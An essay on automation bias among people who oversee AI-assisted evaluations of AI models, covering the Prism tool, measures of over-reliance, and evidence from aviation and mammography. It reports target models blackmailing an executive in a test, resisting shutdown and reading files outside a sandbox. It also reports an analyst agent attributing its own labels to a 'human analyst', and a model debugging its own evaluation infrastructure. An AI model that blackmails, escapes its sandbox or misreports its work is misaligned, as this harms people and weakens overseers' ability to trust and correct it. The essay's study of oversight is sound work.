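# Automation bias in people who oversee AI-generated evidence about AI

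## How AI systems produce evidence about other AI systems, and where people check it

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and give too little weight to contrary information. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits, and later among clinicians who use decision-support software. It now also matters to people who test AI models, because they increasingly use other AI models to do much of the work. An AI system proposes what might be wrong with a model, writes the tests, judges the results and drafts the summary. A person must then catch the system's mistakes and decide what to believe. Mistakes get through if that person trusts the AI too readily, settles on its suggestions or stops searching independently. Researchers have far more evidence on this from aviation and medicine than from people who audit AI.

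Every such evaluation involves three parties. The *target model* is the AI system being examined. The *assistant* is the AI system that proposes hypotheses, writes tests, judges results or summarises them. The *overseer* is the person who must decide what the evidence shows about the target model.

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published by the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company looked for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour before release. The company generated tens of thousands of evaluation transcripts. Models did much of the reviewing, and experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand. If the hand-read transcripts came from that pool, people read about one in a hundred. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's broadest alignment test, people write about 1,150 scenarios, an investigator model runs 2,300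 sessions with each target model, and a separate judge model scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. If the judge scores every session on every dimension, it produces about 69,000 scores per target model, far more than a team could check by hand.

Anthropic acknowledges that its internal evaluations missed several recent incidents that outside evaluators caught. In one, a partner noticed Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox (the sealed environment in which a test runs), and then found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Reviewers may have been too trusting, or the tests may not have covered the behaviour. Anthropic says that its automated audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of scenarios with several agents.

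### The five stages of an AI-assisted evaluation

An AI-assisted evaluation has five stages: forming a hypothesis, writing test cases, running them, judging the results, and summarising the findings for a decision. Prism, an open-source tool that Louis Thomson built under the mentorship of Victoria Krakovna, uses AI agents at all five. Thomson's worked example uses a well-known blackmail test in which the target model plays a company's email assistant. The model learns from the inbox that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. The test measures how often the model uses the affair to blackmail the executive. Thomson asked Prism to pick three fixed features of this scenario and find out how they affect behaviour, mainly in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. He sent no further messages until the investigation was over.

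Prism's lead agent, the orchestrator, forms the hypotheses. It chose to study a sentence that praises working independently, an instruction to consider threats to the model's own goals, and a promise that nobody will read the model's private notes. The overseer sees a short plan with these three items. Thomson calls the space of possible features vast (the severity of the secret, the urgency, the actions open to the model), and the plan omits nearly all of it. Prism has a discussion phase in which the user can challenge the plan, but this run skipped it.

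An explorer agent then turns each hypothesis into test cases. For the sentence about independence, it helped set up three versions of the prompt: the original, one without the relevant lines, and a placebo with neutral lines of the same length in their place, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of a shorter prompt. It also warned that a failed text replacement would produce no error message, and the experiment would then show no effect simply because the "changed" prompt was identical to the original. All of this passes between agents, so an overseer has to read the internal reports to see it.

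An executor agent runs the tests. In this experiment, it ran each version 40 times and reported that all 120 runs had finished without errors. It is designed to report only this, so that the orchestrator briefs the next agent without information about how the target model behaved. An overseer who checks at this point learns that the tests ran without errors but nothing about the target model.

The analyst agent judges the transcripts without knowing the hypothesis, and it sees the experimental conditions only as shuffled letters. Thomson calls this arrangement the hypothesis firewall. The agent writes classifiers to detect particular behaviours and compares their labels with those of a model from another company. The resulting report gives percentages with error bars and a few excerpts. Even a careful report like this can mislead a hurried reader. The analyst listed close agreement among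 three labellers, including a "human analyst" who had labelled 24 transcripts. But no person took part in the run, and the report elsewhere credits those labels to the analyst agent itself. Someone skimming the page would probably conclude that a human had checked the sample.

Finally, the orchestrator writes up the findings for the overseer. Its instructions forbid leaving out steps that undermine the account, and in this case it reported an early result that did not hold up, which the overseer could not otherwise have seen. That experiment suggested that removing the instruction about the model's own goals cut resistance to shutdown in Claude Opus 4.6, the second target model, from 88% to 55%. But the classifier used had only mediocre agreement with the check labels (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The effect disappeared with a better classifier (0.80) and more runs, which gave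 figures of 78% and 75%.

Readers outside a laboratory see even less. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness of being in a test. An investigator with interpretability tools had examined each transcript, and a judge model had scored it. cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the wording and incomplete results left it unclear how common such awareness was. AI also assists with the final judgment. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) both include a section in which Claude reviews the assessment.

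There are good reasons to use an assistant for this work. Thomson points out that human-led evaluations have often relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, whereas Prism uses placebo prompts and a blinded analyst. It should be compared with ordinary human evaluators, who also make plenty of mistakes. Prism's firewall protects one AI agent from another's expectations, but nothing similar protects the human reader, who gets a report that gives the verdict before the evidence.

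### Automation bias and related errors

In a much simpler hypothetical case, the hidden-fault audit, an overseer must decide whether a target model hides a fault. An AI assistant proposes five hypotheses about what the fault might be, writes 100 test cases, and runs them. It then gives a verdict on each transcript, flagging 8 and clearing 92.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which uses ideas from human-factors research to study AI models that audit code, distinguishes two kinds of error. A *commission error* means acting on a wrong output of the assistant, as when one of the 8 flags is mistaken and the overseer reports a fault that does not exist. An *omission error* means missing a problem because the assistant did not report it. The fault may be visible in one of the 92 cleared transcripts, which the overseer never opened, or it may be of a sixth kind that none of the hypotheses mentioned.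 The two errors are harder to separate here than in a cockpit, where an alarm either sounds or stays silent, because the assistant also explicitly reports "no fault". If the overseer reads a transcript and agrees with a wrong "no fault" verdict, it makes sense to count that as a commission error, because the overseer accepted a wrong output.

Automation bias overlaps with complacency but differs from it, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Complacency is a lapse of attention in which the overseer stops checking because the assistant has seemed reliable. Automation bias can also affect an overseer who checks diligently, reads the transcript and notices evidence against the verdict, but discounts it because the verdict came from a machine. Someone reviewing a log of which transcripts the overseer opened would see the complacency but could easily miss the automation bias.

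*Anchoring* is the pull of the first value or idea someone meets, whatever its source. If the assistant estimates that the target model misbehaves in 8% of cases, the overseer's own estimate may drift towards 8%, and it might drift just as far if a colleague had supplied the number. For this reason, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a computational pathology study, treats anchoring and automation bias as separate effects. It traces the term "automation bias" to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. *Confirmation bias* means favouring information that fits what one already believes. An overseer who expects the target model to be safe will find the 92 clear verdicts more convincing than the 8 flags, so this bias could even make them trust the assistant less when it flags a problem.

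An experimenter can use the hidden-fault audit to distinguish automation bias from anchoring and confirmation bias. Attributing the same verdicts to a person instead of an AI tests for automation bias. Showing the verdicts after the overseer has made an estimate tests for anchoring, and recording what the overseer believed at the start tests for confirmation bias. Most real audits do none of this, so when an overseer agrees with a wrong verdict, usually no one can tell which bias was responsible.

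*Over-reliance* means following the assistant where it is wrong and the person would have done better alone, so agreeing with a wrong verdict is not always over-reliance. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring the assistant where it is right. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes automation bias as often the more dangerous of the two failings. That seems less obvious in safety testing, where ignoring a correct warning could put a dangerous model into use. To measure either failing, researchers need to know how well the overseer performs alone and the *deference baseline*, which is the accuracy an overseer would reach by always accepting the assistant's answer.

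*Scalable oversight*, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight, means using AI to help people judge systems more capable than themselves. A *seeded error* is a known mistake added to an overseer's workload to measure how often the overseer catches such mistakes.

### The International AI Safety Report on automation bias

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. They report that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people using older, non-AI automation both missed problems the system failed to flag and followed its wrong advice. They also find evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

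Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. This looks like the evidence in the passage closest to the hidden-fault audit, since an overseer who reviews 100 verdicts is also annotating, and overturning a verdict usually takes more work than accepting it. But the participants were not investigating an AI model, and professional evaluators may be warier. The effect of effort seems more likely to carry over than the effect of attitude.

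Bengio and colleagues mention several possible remedies, including giving users accurate expectations of a system, making them think slowly and deliberately, holding them accountable, and running "reliance drills" that periodically test whether staff lean too heavily on AI. They add that people delegate to AI because it is convenient, so a remedy that makes them do the work again removes some of the benefit. They also cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% within three months after AI was introduced. Loss of skill is a separate problem from automation bias, but it would leave overseers less able to notice that an assistant was wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider it highly speculative that such losses could weaken human oversight of AI across critical sectors.

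### How auditing an AI differs from a cockpit or a clinic

Findings about pilots and doctors may not fully apply to people who oversee AI audits, partly because these overseers often never learn the right answer. If a pilot shuts down an engine because of a false alarm, mechanics can inspect the engine, and a biopsy can resolve an unclear scan. An overseer who decides that a target model hides no fault may hear nothing more about it, and so has little chance to learn how far to trust the assistant. Anthropic has released Bloom, which generates and runs evaluations without needing known correct answers, and AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours that lets researchers check whether an audit found the right thing. However, implanted faults may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise in ordinary training.

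The assistant may also resemble the target model and share its defects, which is not a concern with a cockpit warning system and an engine. In Prism, an orchestrator running on Claude investigated a Claude model, among others. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that the evaluators there came largely from the target's own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* recounts that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure that was evaluating it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own measurement in this way. People overseeing such evaluations may therefore have to consider deliberate deception, which pilots do not normally have to consider with their instruments.

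Many questions about a target model have several defensible answers. In Thomson's example, GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 70%, 90% or 100% of the same 20 transcripts, depending on the definition of blackmail. The test's headline score, which requires an email to the executive, the word "blackmail" or "leverage" somewhere in the response, and a judge model's agreement, gives 70%. Dropping the requirement for those words gives 90%. Counting every response that uses the secret as leverage, including through a colleague, gives 100%.

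The choice of definition can reverse a practical conclusion. When Prism removed three instructions from the prompt, the headline score fell from 78% to 26%, but the share of transcripts in which the model used the secret at all fell only from 96% to 90%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model had mostly stopped threatening the executive and started asking sympathetic colleagues to apply the pressure. An overseer who accepted the headline score without asking what it counted would have mistaken this change for a large safety improvement, and checking individual verdicts against the score's definition would not have exposed the mistake.

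## Measuring over-reliance and telling it from sensible deference

An overseer who agrees with the assistant almost every time may be trusting it too much, or may simply have a very good assistant. To tell which, researchers need to know how the overseer does when the assistant is right and, separately, how the overseer does when it is wrong. Let *a* be the assistant's accuracy, *c* the overseer's accuracy when the assistant is right, and *w* the overseer's accuracy when the assistant is wrong. Then:

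team accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·w

Suppose the hidden-fault audit grows to 1,000 verdicts, with a = 0.95, c = 0.99 and w = 0.20. The assistant gets 950 verdicts right, and the overseer wrongly overturns about 9.5 of them. It gets 50 wrong, and the overseer corrects 10. The team ends up with 950.5 correct verdicts, a high accuracy of 95.05%, even though the overseer let through 40 of the assistant's 50 errors.

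An overseer who accepted everything without looking would score 95%, so the checking added only half a correct verdict per thousand cases. Overall accuracy hides a weak check because the assistant is wrong in only 5% of cases. If w rose from 0.20 to 0.80, the errors that pass would fall from 40 to 10 per thousand cases, but team accuracy would rise by just three percentage points, to 98.05%.

The overseer raises accuracy only by correcting more verdicts than they spoil. This requires (1 − a)·w > a·(1 − c), where a is the assistant's accuracy, w is the share of its wrong verdicts that the overseer corrects, and c is the share of its correct verdicts that the overseer accepts. When the assistant is 95% accurate, an overseer who overturns 1% of its correct verdicts has to correct 19% of its errors to break even. When it is 99% accurate, the same overseer has to correct 99% of them. As assistants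 improve, even a small rate of mistaken overrides can make the check lower overall accuracy.

### Measures that need a first decision

A low w does not by itself prove over-reliance, because the overseer might have made the same mistakes alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) brings together data from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in some of the studies) and then decided again. The paper's counts give similarly low values of w for two of them, 0.39 in a study of inflammatory lesions in the small bowel and 0.42 in a study of colorectal lesions. But in the small-bowel study, clinicians had given up a correct answer of their own in only 12% of the cases where an AI error got through, compared with 32% in the colorectal study. In the remaining cases, they had been wrong before they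 saw the AI's answer.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) built two measures around this distinction in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both measures require a known right answer and a decision the person recorded before seeing the advice. Relative self-reliance was 85% in the small-bowel study and 64% in the colorectal one.

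Neither rate includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Excluding them makes sense for measuring reliance, but it leaves out every mistake the two shared, and these made up most of the uncaught AI errors in both clinical studies. An overseer with perfect self-reliance could still miss most of an assistant's errors, so an audit team would also need to know w.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants kept a correct answer 72% of the time when the AI contradicted it, but adopted a correct AI answer only 30% of the time. The researchers read the second figure as severe under-reliance, which seems harsh. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but they had chosen the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, and they had not told participants how accurate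 it was. Including extra errors is a good way to measure w with fewer cases, but it also changes how much trust the AI deserves.

Researchers need to measure both how often people adopt correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because a design change can improve one rate and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice than explanations that listed important features. Compared with no explanation, they also made people less likely to reject wrong advice.

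Many studies use cruder measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Eight reported the *agreement fraction*, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of final decisions that match the system's. If the verdicts in the 1,000-verdict audit are either "fault" or "no fault", the agreement fraction is 98%, which doesn't distinguish the 40 mistaken agreements from the correct ones. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants, so they are also indirect evidence about professional evaluators.

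The usual measure for numerical estimates is the *weight of advice*, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. Suppose an overseer thinks the target model misbehaves in 20% of cases, the assistant's estimate is 8%, and the overseer settles on 11%. The overseer has moved 9 of the 12 percentage points, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it entirely. Whether 0.75 is too high depends on how good the advice was. Researchers also can't calculate the weight for an overseer who saw the assistant's figure first, which is when anchoring is the greatest concern.

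### Sensitivity, criterion and flip rate

An overseer can improve on some of these measures simply by agreeing more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain is therefore not evidence that participants got better at telling good advice from bad.

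Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, measures an overseer's sensitivity and criterion separately. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer distinguishes the assistant's wrong verdicts from its right ones. The *criterion* is how much suspicion the overseer needs before overriding. To estimate both, researchers need many verdicts known to be wrong and many known to be right. They convert the share of wrong verdicts overridden and the share of right verdicts overridden into z-scores, which are positions on a standard bell curve. Sensitivity is the first z-score minus the second, and the criterion is the negative of their average.

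The overseer in the 1,000-verdict audit overrides 20% of wrong verdicts and 1% of right ones. That gives a sensitivity of about 1.5 (0 would mean guessing) and a criterion of about 1.6 (0 would mean no bias toward accepting or overriding). So this overseer has some ability to spot errors but rarely acts on it. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, the overseer would catch about 39 of the 50 errors instead of 10, but would also overturn about 218 correct verdicts, and team accuracy would fall to 77%.

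All of these measures except the weight of advice and the agreement fraction require a right answer, and many audit decisions have none, such as whether a behaviour is serious enough to delay a release. For these decisions, researchers can use the *flip rate*. They randomly assign which option the assistant favours, then measure how much people's choices change with it. If 60% of overseers choose delay when the assistant favours delay, and 35% choose it when the assistant favours release, the flip rate is 25 percentage points. Because the assistant's preference is random, it carries no information about the case, but the assistant's arguments might. A high flip rate therefore shows strong influence but not necessarily bad judgment.

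Another approach is to examine the overseer's reasoning. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, propose treating over-reliance as base-rate neglect, the common mistake of ignoring how likely something was before the new evidence. Suppose 1% of transcripts contain a fault, and the assistant flags 90% of the faulty transcripts and 5% of the sound ones. In 10,000 transcripts, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495, so a flagged transcript has only about a 15% chance of being faulty. An overseer who takes a flag to mean a 90% chance of a fault is relying on it too much, even if that transcript turns out to be faulty. The proposal is theoretical, and in a real audit the share of faulty transcripts is often unknown.

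### The case for deferring to a better judge

Suppose that an overseer working alone would get 80% of verdicts right and knows that the assistant gets 95% right. If nothing in the transcripts helps the overseer tell which of the assistant's verdicts are wrong, overriding it will do more harm than good on average. Schemmer and colleagues agree that if an AI's errors are random and undetectable, people who want the best performance should always follow it when it is better on average than they are. An overseer who did this would let all 50 errors pass but would be reasoning well, so calling it bias would be misleading.

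Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, leads to contradictions. The 1,000-verdict audit illustrates the problem if c is 0.98 instead of 0.99. The overseer then overturns 19 correct verdicts and still corrects only 10 wrong ones. The team scores 94.1%, less than the assistant alone, which suggests the overseer should have relied on it more. Yet 40 of the team's 59 mistakes came from accepting wrong verdicts, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance.

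Guo and colleagues instead compare the overseer with an ideal reasoner who has the same information. They look only at cases where the overseer's own answer differs from the AI's, and measure how often the overseer sides with the AI. An overseer who does so more often than the ideal reasoner would is over-relying. They also split the overseer's shortfall into the loss from siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from siding with it in the wrong cases.

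Suppose the ideal reasoner would score 98% in the 1,000-verdict audit, but 97% if it had to side with the assistant exactly as often as the real overseer does and could still choose the best cases for doing so. The real overseer scores 95.05%. The overall level of reliance then accounts for 1 percentage point of the shortfall, and choosing the wrong cases accounts for 1.95 points. Telling this overseer to trust the assistant less, or more, would recover at most the 1 point. The drawback of this method is that researchers need the overseer's own answer in every case and enough data to estimate what an ideal reasoner would do.

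A safety check is valuable in the cases where the assistant fails, and an overseer who always defers leaves the results exactly as they would have been with no overseer. This objection considerably changes what sensible deference looks like, but it does not refute the argument for deference, since Guo and colleagues allow some mistakes to be worse than others.

If missing an error and overturning a correct verdict are equally bad, the overseer in the original 1,000-verdict audit should override even less often. At that level of sensitivity, the best policy catches only about 5 of the 50 errors, overturns about 3 correct verdicts, and reaches 95.2% accuracy. If missing an error is 19 times as bad, the best criterion is 0, which catches 39 errors but lowers accuracy to 77%. A ratio of 19 or more seems plausible for some audits, because a needless override may only require a second reading,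 while a missed error may do far more harm. In those audits, the original overseer would override far too rarely, despite overriding slightly too often when judged on accuracy.

The argument for deference also assumes that the overseer knows how accurate the assistant is and that the assistant's errors are random. Evaluators can measure accuracy only on cases with known answers, and the figure may not hold for a new target model. The errors may also cluster. If the 40 uncaught errors all concern the same hidden fault, the audit has missed that fault completely, despite the 95% accuracy. Still, catching errors cannot be the only goal, since an overseer who rejected every verdict would catch all 50 but would be useless for telling correct verdicts from wrong ones.

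### Comparing teams with the deference baseline

An oversight protocol that does worse than always accepting the assistant's answer, after accounting for how serious different mistakes are, wastes the overseer's time or does harm. Comparing the team only with unaided people is too weak a test, because people can improve just by copying a better assistant. In a fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, individual raters working alone were 75.1% accurate and the AI 87.7%, so raters could have gained more than 12 percentage points by copying it. One combination of AI and human ratings did better still, at 91.3%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, call for testing protocols against simple deference, and found no overall advantage for the ones they tried.

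Even beating the baseline does not prove that people are good at checking. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and suggest that some of its success may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) divides problems into those the AI can solve alone and those it cannot, to separate copying from other benefits of working with AI. When a decision has many parts, researchers may have to simulate the baseline. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) does this by calculating the quality of unaided clinicians' decisions that happened to match the AI's advice.

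*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known evidence on how human-AI teams compare with the better of the two partners working alone. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and it reports differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be combined. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.23. Teams beat the better partner by 0.46 when that was the person, but fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI.

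Two of the tasks Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, both from a single set of experiments, illustrate the difference. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI again 73%, and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, we are likely to be rather poor at overseeing systems more capable than ourselves.

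The results also depended on the type of task. Teams scored 0.27 below the better partner when choosing among fixed options, as most verdicts on transcripts require. They scored 0.19 above the better partner when creating something open-ended, as an overseer does when proposing hypotheses, but that gain came from only 34 results and could be due to chance. The overall effect may also be changing, since Recchia and colleagues note that the 2022–23 experiments alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

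A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone because they trust it too little. Campagner and colleagues prove that a team beats an AI more accurate than the person exactly when the person's correct overrides outnumber the mistaken ones, provided the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with. Teams in four of their seven clinical studies failed this test. The researchers describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but from their counts, these teams seem to have lost accuracy mostly through under-reliance. In all four studies, clinicians kept at least 84% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but rejected its correct advice in at least 59% of the cases where they had first been wrong.

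A newer meta-analysis covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner, by 0.35. The second gap fell to 0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. The review is itself an AI-assisted evaluation with limited human checking. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and call this a sanity check.

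Both meta-analyses cover a wide range of tasks, so they are indirect evidence about people who audit AI models. In the newer one, only 171 of 1,955 results (about 9%) included the deference baseline, which is the AI's score when working alone. Without that score, readers can't tell whether participants would have done better by accepting every answer.

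## Missing what the assistant does not report

An overseer can correct a verdict only after looking at it, and in a large audit nobody looks at most of the verdicts. A fault that the assistant fails to report therefore tends to stay hidden. These omission errors can result from a series of choices that each seem reasonable.

In the earlier example, 1% of the 10,000 transcripts are faulty. The assistant flags 585 transcripts, of which 90 are faulty, and clears the other 9,415, of which 10 are faulty. If a transcript takes five minutes to read, an overseer reading the flagged ones finds a fault about every half hour, while an overseer reading the cleared ones finds one about every 78 hours, or roughly two working weeks.

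The overseer sensibly starts with the flagged transcripts. After a few batches, the cleared transcripts the overseer sampled have all turned out fine, and reading more of them feels like a waste of time, so the overseer samples fewer or skims them. At first the overseer took a missing flag to mean only that the assistant had found nothing, but gradually comes to treat it as a sign that nothing is wrong. The work itself does little to correct this belief, because a cleared transcript with an unseen fault looks just like a sound one in the records.

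Most of the evidence that people behave this way comes from aviation and breast screening, so it is indirect evidence about AI audits.

### Events that a cockpit aid does not announce

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulated "glass cockpit", where screens and flight computers replace most of the dials. Pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that came without an alert. (Pilots who received a false engine-fire warning all shut the engine down.) Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. When pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. An overseer's account of what they checked may be equally unreliable.

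All of these pilots had automation, so the study can't show how many failures they would have missed without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without automation in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond, and half had only the instruments. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same events on the same instruments, so this is strong evidence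 that having the aid caused most of the misses.

The aid still improved overall accuracy. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it, even though they also followed about four of its six wrong instructions. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore not have noticed the missed events.

The students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so knowing that a system is imperfect is evidently not enough to keep people looking. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44). It is unclear what the students did with the attention they saved, because they did no better at the joystick task than the other group and found the work no easier.

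In a follow-up with 144 students, all of whom had the aid, Skitka found no significant difference in missed events between two-person crews and people working alone. The average was 1.85 missed events out of six. The second person also had multiplication problems to solve, so the study tested a busy colleague rather than a dedicated checker. Neither teaching students about omission errors nor adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages had a detectable effect on how many events they missed. The second result is hardly surprising, since the reminder appeared only when the aid had announced something.

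### How attention moves away

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at noticing malfunctions the system had missed. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed these malfunctions very well, whether or not the reliability varied.

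This suggests that people miss things mainly because other tasks compete for their attention, and less because they are unable to monitor. Most overseers have such tasks, including reading the flagged transcripts and writing up the findings. The result for constant reliability is also awkward, because most audit teams would want a steady assistant.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built a model of attention from findings like these. It starts with a person's tendency to monitor a system less than they should, which depends on their attitudes and on how reliable the system has been. When they are busy with other tasks, this tendency leads them to pay less attention to the raw information. Nothing bad usually happens, because the system is usually right, and each uneventful lapse strengthens the tendency. Parasuraman and Manzey call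 this "learned carelessness". Noticing a failure weakens the tendency by lowering the person's trust, which then slowly recovers. The model treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

The model implies that people need to notice some failures to stay careful. Overseers of AI audits often never learn the right answer, so the model predicts that their carelessness could keep growing for longer than a pilot's. Testing this would require audits with known answers.

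Professional experience gives only limited protection. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed, considerably fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they worked without the aid.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Breast-screening software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that the person reading it does not overlook them, much as an assistant flags transcripts for an overseer.

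*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study in which 20 professional mammogram readers used CAD software on 60 cases, half of them cancers. The researchers chose the cases so that the software failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, marking only the wrong areas in 11 and nothing in nine. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the software. The table gives the share of correct decisions about whether to call the patient back for more tests.

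| Type of case | Readers with the software | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, right area marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only wrong areas marked | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, something marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, nothing marked | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference is for cancers that the software left unmarked. Alberdi and colleagues used ratings from six experienced readers to identify six cancers that were probably undetectable, four of them unmarked. Excluding these, readers caught 33% of unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

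The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results, so they could not assign readers at random. Part of the difference is probably that the readers with the software were generally more reluctant to call patients back, since they did worse on every type of cancer and better on both types of healthy case. On the z-score scale, the groups differ by 0.7 for unmarked cancers (0.5 without the undetectable ones) and by about 0.3 to 0.4 for every other type of case. The missing marks therefore seem to have had their own effect, though a smaller one than it appears from the raw percentages.

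Alberdi and colleagues propose two ways a missing mark could mislead a reader. Readers may have stopped searching too early, which would be complacency. Or they may have seen something odd and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. That would be automation bias, and it would mean readers were using the software for diagnosis, which is not its purpose. Alberdi (2009) warns that the word "over-reliance" can hide the causes of such errors, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address all of them. For example, if an overseer reads a cleared transcript and dismisses signs of a problem in it, a rule requiring them to open more transcripts won't help much.

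It was also partly reasonable for the readers to trust the absence of marks. The software averaged about two marks per case, most of them false alarms, so a case with no marks was more informative than a case with some. The readers had learned this in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included only one or two unmarked cancers, among 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers that the software would do worse. Of the ten readers who later answered a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as before. An overseer could make the same mistake if an assistant that worked well on one target model did badly on the next.

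Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the software. The original researchers had found no significant overall effect. Povyakalo and colleagues looked at how the effect varied with the cancer's difficulty and the reader's skill. They measured difficulty by the share of readers who missed the cancer unaided, and skill by the share of cancers a reader called back minus the share of healthy cases they called back.

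With the software, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones with it, a drop from about 40% to 26%. The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones, and the missing marks may have led the most skilled readers to dismiss cancers they would otherwise have caught.

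The second result rests on only about 90 decisions in each condition, and the researchers chose the cutoffs after looking at the data. Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, because the six readers were classed as the most skilled using the same unaided readings that serve as their baseline. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this because they found no significant correlation between readers' skill scores and the share of cancers they caught. But the test came close to significance (p = 0.08), so it is only weak evidence against regression to the mean. The drop may be smaller than 14.5 points, but the reanalysis gives good reason not to treat an average effect of zero as proof that an assistant does no harm.

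### Why people miss rare faults

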